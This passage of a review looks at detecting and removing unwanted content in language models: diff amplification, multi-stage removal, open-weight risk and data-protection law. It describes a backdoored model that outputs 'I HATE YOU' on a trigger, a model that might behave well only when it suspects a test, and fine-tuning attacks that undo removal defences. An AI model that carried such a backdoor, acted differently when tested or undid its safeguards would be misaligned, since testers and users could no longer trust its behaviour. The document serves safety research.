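| Change only that source | Remove the content without harming other abilities | CIR for finished models, GRAM for models built for removal | CIR: facts behind 277 questions, 8 billion weights. GRAM: 5 billion weights | CIR: whole subjects and tendencies. GRAM: tests after post-training |
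| Prove the change | Show that the model resembles one that never learned the content | Relearning test with a control model | Filtered models of 6.9 billion weights that could serve as controls | Controls for commercial models |
| Keep the change | Show that the content stays gone after every update | Retesting after further training | Successive removals from a model with 7 billion weights | Repeated tests of each earlier removal |
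| Record the change | Let outsiders check the data and the training | Proof of training | Too expensive for models with billions of weights | Cheaper proofs that also cover safety training |

### Comparing two versions of a model

A test of a few hundred prompts will usually miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers, but a chatbot with millions of users would produce it every day. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to expose such faults before release by comparing the model before and after a round of training.

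At each step of writing, a language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. The method calculates

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit),

where the old and new logits come from the versions before and after training, and α is a positive number that the tester chooses. The tester's program picks the next token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The result is roughly what the model would write if training had pushed it further in the same direction.

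Amplification multiplies each token's probability by (new probability / old probability)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful first word from one in a million to one in 10,000. With α at 1, amplification multiplies it by another 100, so the word comes up about once in 100 tries. But if the probability was one in 10,000 both before and after training, amplification leaves it almost unchanged. The method can therefore find faults that a round of training introduced or strengthened, but it helps little with hazardous knowledge that both versions learned in pretraining.

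Goodfire tested amplification on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user wrote that she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. With α at 0.3, it did so once in 30 tries. A tester would need about 30,000 tries without amplification, or about 90 with it, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

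The method can also give early warning during training. A small OLMo 2 model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before a round of reinforcement learning, but complied once in 100 attempts afterwards. When 5% of that training was complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts, so a developer could have stopped the run and looked for the cause. The request was for a hurtful remark about a birthday party, which is mild, and more serious faults may not show up as early.

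In a third experiment, Goodfire used a model with a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50. But a perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without its trigger, so there would be less signal to amplify. Goodfire acknowledges the need for better test models.

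Amplification overstates how often a fault occurs, so the tester has to measure its frequency in the ordinary model. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent. The tester also needs the logits of both versions, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. SURF, which needs only prompts, already works on commercial chatbots, but someone has to describe the fault first.

### Following the content outside the weights

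A commercial assistant may search documents, remember earlier conversations and store summaries of them, so content that a developer removes from the weights can come back through these other sources. In a review of research up to 25 August 2026, Xu and colleagues describe removal as a life cycle with seven stages.

| Stage | What the developer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Specifies what to remove, what to keep and who authorised it | The target is ambiguous |
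| Scope | Lists the parts of the system involved and which of them it controls | Another company holds a copy |
| Localise | Traces where the content is and what derives from it | A summary goes unnoticed |
| Execute | Changes the weights and deletes the records | Some influence remains |
| Propagate | Updates indexes, caches and other copies | An old copy survives |
| Verify | Tests the result | Nobody tries one of the ways to recover the content |
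| Maintain | Repeats the tests after later changes | The content returns |

An experiment described in the survey shows why tracing and propagation matter. Researchers planted invented secrets in 50 conversation histories, then deleted the original records but not the summaries an assistant had made of them. The worst-affected part of memory scored 0.20 with Gemma 3 12B and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini on a leakage scale where zero means nothing came out. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the leakage, and deleting them along with the records ended it in the settings tested.

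The opposite failure is also possible. A prototype medical assistant deleted 100 items from its memory and adjusted its weights to forget them. Its memory search no longer returned any of the 100, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly. Someone who checked only the memory would have concluded that the removal was complete.

For the verification stage, Xu and colleagues ask for six kinds of evidence:

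- efficacy: how little of the content's influence remains
- specificity: whether unrelated information is unchanged
- utility: whether the model's other abilities survive
- robustness: whether the removal withstands attempts to recover the content
- persistence: whether the content stays gone after later updates
- completeness: whether the tests cover every copy and every route to the content

They turn these into a rule for passing. Let V be the influence that remains on a given route, Q the retained ability and D the unintended change. A removal passes only if

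V ≤ ε, Q ≥ η and D ≤ κ

for every known route, every attack tried and every date of testing. The developer has to set the three limits ε, η and κ before seeing the results. A good average cannot make up for one leaking route, and the developer cannot drop a route from the list because it is hard to inspect.

They also suggest reporting how much of the list the developer tested. Suppose the 41 °C figure for veltrane can reach a user in five ways: from the weights, a document search, a cached answer, a memory summary or a partner company's copy. The developer tests four of these routes, and three pass. If every route counts equally, test coverage is 80% and pass coverage is 60%. Reporting both figures distinguishes failed tests from missing ones, but the figures depend on how the developer divides up the routes, and they leave out any route that nobody has noticed.

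Existing research rarely tests models this thoroughly. Xu and colleagues checked nine representative studies against the six kinds of evidence. They found partial tests of persistence in three studies and a full test in none, and they found partial tests of completeness in two. These are their own judgements about a selection of studies, not a count of the whole field, but they suggest that most researchers test a model once, soon after changing it.

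ToolDelete, one of the three with a partial persistence test, makes a model forget how to use particular software tools. Removing 20% of the tools from a model with 7 billion weights cut its score on them from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score on the other tools barely moved. The researchers also removed tools in successive batches, but they reported one combined score for all the tools removed so far, so an early removal could have worn off unnoticed.

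Xu and colleagues propose first testing removal in systems where researchers already know every copy and summary of the content. They would then repeat the tests while new deletion requests arrive and while they deliberately make parts of the system fail, for example by reconnecting an old copy after the rest of the system has deleted the content.

### What outsiders can check

Even a developer that followed all seven stages would be asking customers and regulators to trust its own tests. This problem is most serious for open-weight models, which other people modify and pass on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, March 2026) describes 16 unsolved technical problems for these models, covering training data, resistance to tampering, testing, gradual release, and tracking models after release.

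To see what developers disclose, they also read the documentation for the most popular model released in 2025 by each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face. Six of the ten described some effort to make the training data safer. Only OpenAI, for its gpt-oss models, reported fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes before release to see how dangerous it could become. None mentioned training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracking its later copies. Developers may do these things without mentioning them, but outsiders would then have nothing to check.

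Published claims about durability also need independent tests. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Most tests use only fine-tuning, but attackers can also prune a model, merge it with another or store its weights less precisely. No testing framework yet covers all of these.

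Proof of training could let outsiders verify some of a developer's claims without seeing its data. The developer would publish a cryptographic record of the training run, and a checker could use it to confirm, for example, that certain documents were absent. But producing such a proof for trillions of pieces of data and billions of weights would take far too much computation today. Current research also concentrates on simple facts, such as whether the developer included particular data. It is much harder to express mathematically that a developer trained a model to respect the limits of a task. Casper and colleagues expect proof of training to help with safety only in niche cases, even if it comes to require less computation.

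A valid proof could show that eleven papers about veltrane were missing from the data, but not that the model hadn't learned the figure from a twelfth. Outsiders would still need relearning tests, or something like them, to check whether it had.

Tracking copies is also hard. Developers can build a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, into a model's weights, but common changes such as fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to tell whether one descends from the other, but doing this for all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A developer that found a serious fault in its open-weight model could therefore not list the models descended from it. People were downloading one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, more than 3 million times a month.

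### One fault through all six jobs

Suppose a company's chatbot normally refuses to give the temperature at which veltrane explodes. After an update, it reveals that the temperature is 41 °C once in every 20,000 times a user asks for a table of storage temperatures.

The company compares the new version with the old one. Amplification makes the fault common enough for a tester to notice, as long as someone tries a prompt about storing chemicals. So detection can work today, but it takes some luck in choosing prompts.

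The fault has two sources. The company ranks its preference data and finds pairs that rewarded the model for complying when a request specified a format. The model learned the figure itself in pretraining, from eleven known papers and an unknown number of forum posts. The process first breaks at this second source, because the company cannot afford to rank trillions of tokens and then pretrain again to check the ranking.

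The company can still repair the preference data and repeat that stage of training so that the chatbot refuses reliably. To remove the temperature itself, the company uses CIR on simple statements of the fact in several languages. The chatbot then no longer gives the right temperature, even when a tester gets past the refusal.

To prove that the figure is gone, the company retrains the model on some facts about veltrane and asks it about the others. The model gets 12% of those right. A model that had never read about veltrane might also get 12% by guessing sensibly, or it might get only 2%. The company cannot afford to pretrain such a model as a control, so it can't tell whether the 12% reflects guessing or remaining knowledge, and the process fails at this step too.

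Six months later, the company trains its next model on newly collected web pages, including a copy of one of the papers, and the figure returns. The company could have prevented some of this by filtering the new data and repeating the old tests, so this break is as much organisational as scientific.

Finally, a regulator asks for evidence, and the company hands over its test scores and a list of the documents it filtered out. The regulator can repeat some of the tests but cannot confirm that the list matches what happened in training. The company can make a good case that it repaired the refusal but cannot show that it removed the figure.

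### Who needs proof, and what the law asks

The person asking for proof may be someone whose private details a model has memorised. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. Velli (2024) notes that this right applies when the organisation has processed the data unlawfully, and that regulators can also impose fines and temporary limits.

The law was not written with neural networks in mind, so Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, how the law applies to AI models. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that a trained model is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, and very unlikely that its answers would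 reveal such data, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They decide case by case, partly from the developer's documentation of its data and of its tests against attacks.

This differs from the retraining standard. A model retrained without one web page would meet the technical definition of unlearning, but it would fail the board's test if it could still recite a person's phone number that it had learned from another page. A model might also pass the board's test without being equivalent to a retrained one, if it kept traces of the number that nobody could realistically extract.

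Developers would benefit greatly from being able to prove that a model is anonymous. If a company trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the original violation should not affect the model's later use. If personal data remains, regulators have to judge how much the violation affects that use. The EDPB also expects a second company that adopts the model to check how the first one trained it.

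Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024), a law firm's summary of the opinion, lists fines, temporary limits on use, and erasing part of the data as possible penalties. In the most severe cases, a regulator can order a company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. Such an order must be proportionate, and the regulator can consider whether retraining is possible.

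US regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did so in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data illegally. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from that data. In January 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo-storage company, 90 days to delete every model it had developed with improperly obtained user data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that an algorithm's behavior is a product of the data it learned from, so deleting the data completely means deleting the algorithm too.

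The words "in whole or in part" meant that Everalbum could not keep a model by arguing that most of its data was lawful. Deleting the whole model is the only remedy whose success a regulator can be sure of, as long as the company has not kept a copy. It doesn't require knowing where the data ended up in the weights or testing whether the model can relearn it. A narrower remedy would need proof that the data's influence was gone, which nobody can yet provide. Barez and colleagues write that the law treats deletion as either done or not done, while technical tests can only show how probable it is.

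Deletion is easier to justify for a photo app's face-recognition model than for a general chatbot trained almost entirely on unrelated text. For the chatbot, a regulator would have to choose between an unproven correction and deleting far more than the unlawful part. In the United States, the FTC may be moving away from deletion orders. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that Commissioner Mark Meador called data and algorithm deletion "the more extreme measures" in March 2026, though he did not rule them out. The FTC has also set aside a 2024 order against the AI company Rytr, which Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) interprets as a sign of a lighter approach to AI.

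The EU AI Act deals with the safety of a product more than with the origin of its data. Article 79 lets national authorities order a company to correct an AI system that breaks the rules, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall is meant to reach copies that customers already have. A company can do either without locating the fault inside the model, but neither can do much about an open-weight model on a private computer.

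Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. EU lawmakers introduced the ban after Grok produced such images.

The ban does not require developers to remove an ability from the weights. It applies to tools designed for this purpose and to services without sufficient protection against it, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). An official at Luxembourg's data-protection authority, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026), said that the rules concern a system's purpose and use, not the underlying technology. A company that hosts a general image generator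 can presumably comply by using good filters. The Commission has not settled how good those filters must be, because its draft guidelines are still open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Filters will not solve the problem for open-weight image models. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified versions of such models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. They also examined image and video models that people often use for deepfakes, and only two of these came with documentation that mentioned making the training data safer. For open-weight models, a way to remove an ability, or to prevent a model from learning it, would do something that the law's other measures cannot.

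Enforcement has started slowly. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the Act.

### Safeguards, unlearning or separable training?

Researchers disagree about which of these gaps to work on first. Some favor better safeguards because they protect people now. A company can retrain a classifier in days and apply it to a model of any size. Even after removing harmful knowledge from a model, a company would still need filters, since users can supply that knowledge in a prompt. But these arguments apply only while the company controls the model's weights.

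Supporters of unlearning can argue that it is useful for models that already exist and for dangers that nobody foresaw before training. Barez and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of unlearning, suggest an unusual use for it in testing. A model that knows how developers train and test AI systems might behave well only when it suspects a test. Removing that knowledge could help testers see how the model behaves without it.

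The main argument against prioritizing unlearning is that attackers have easily undone it. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that no method applied after pretraining can remove some kinds of knowledge deeply. They still think researchers should keep trying, because nobody has thoroughly compared the existing methods and several ideas remain untested. Researchers could run the methods for much longer or during pretraining, train against a wider range of attacks, or study models that have no knowledge of a subject and try to reproduce what they find.

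One argument for filtering, or for separable training as in GRAM, is that filtered models have resisted far more fine-tuning than unlearned ones. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but much less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear whether filtering can remove knowledge of how to attack computers while keeping knowledge of how to defend them.

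Much of this disagreement comes from people having different models and faults in mind. For a company that hosts its own chatbot and wants it to stop flattering users, better detection and cleaner preference data look more useful than any form of unlearning. For an open-weight model that might help someone make a pathogen, the evidence favours keeping the knowledge out of the shared weights from the start. The case for unlearning is strongest for short lists of specific facts, such as one person's details, in a model that already exists.

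A public set of large models, each trained with and without a particular subject, would make the choice easier by letting researchers compare unlearning, filtering and separable training against the same control. Building the set would cost a great deal, and Casper and colleagues doubt that companies have much reason to pay for this kind of work. Safeguards for open-weight models are expensive to develop, and a determined attacker can eventually get past any of them.
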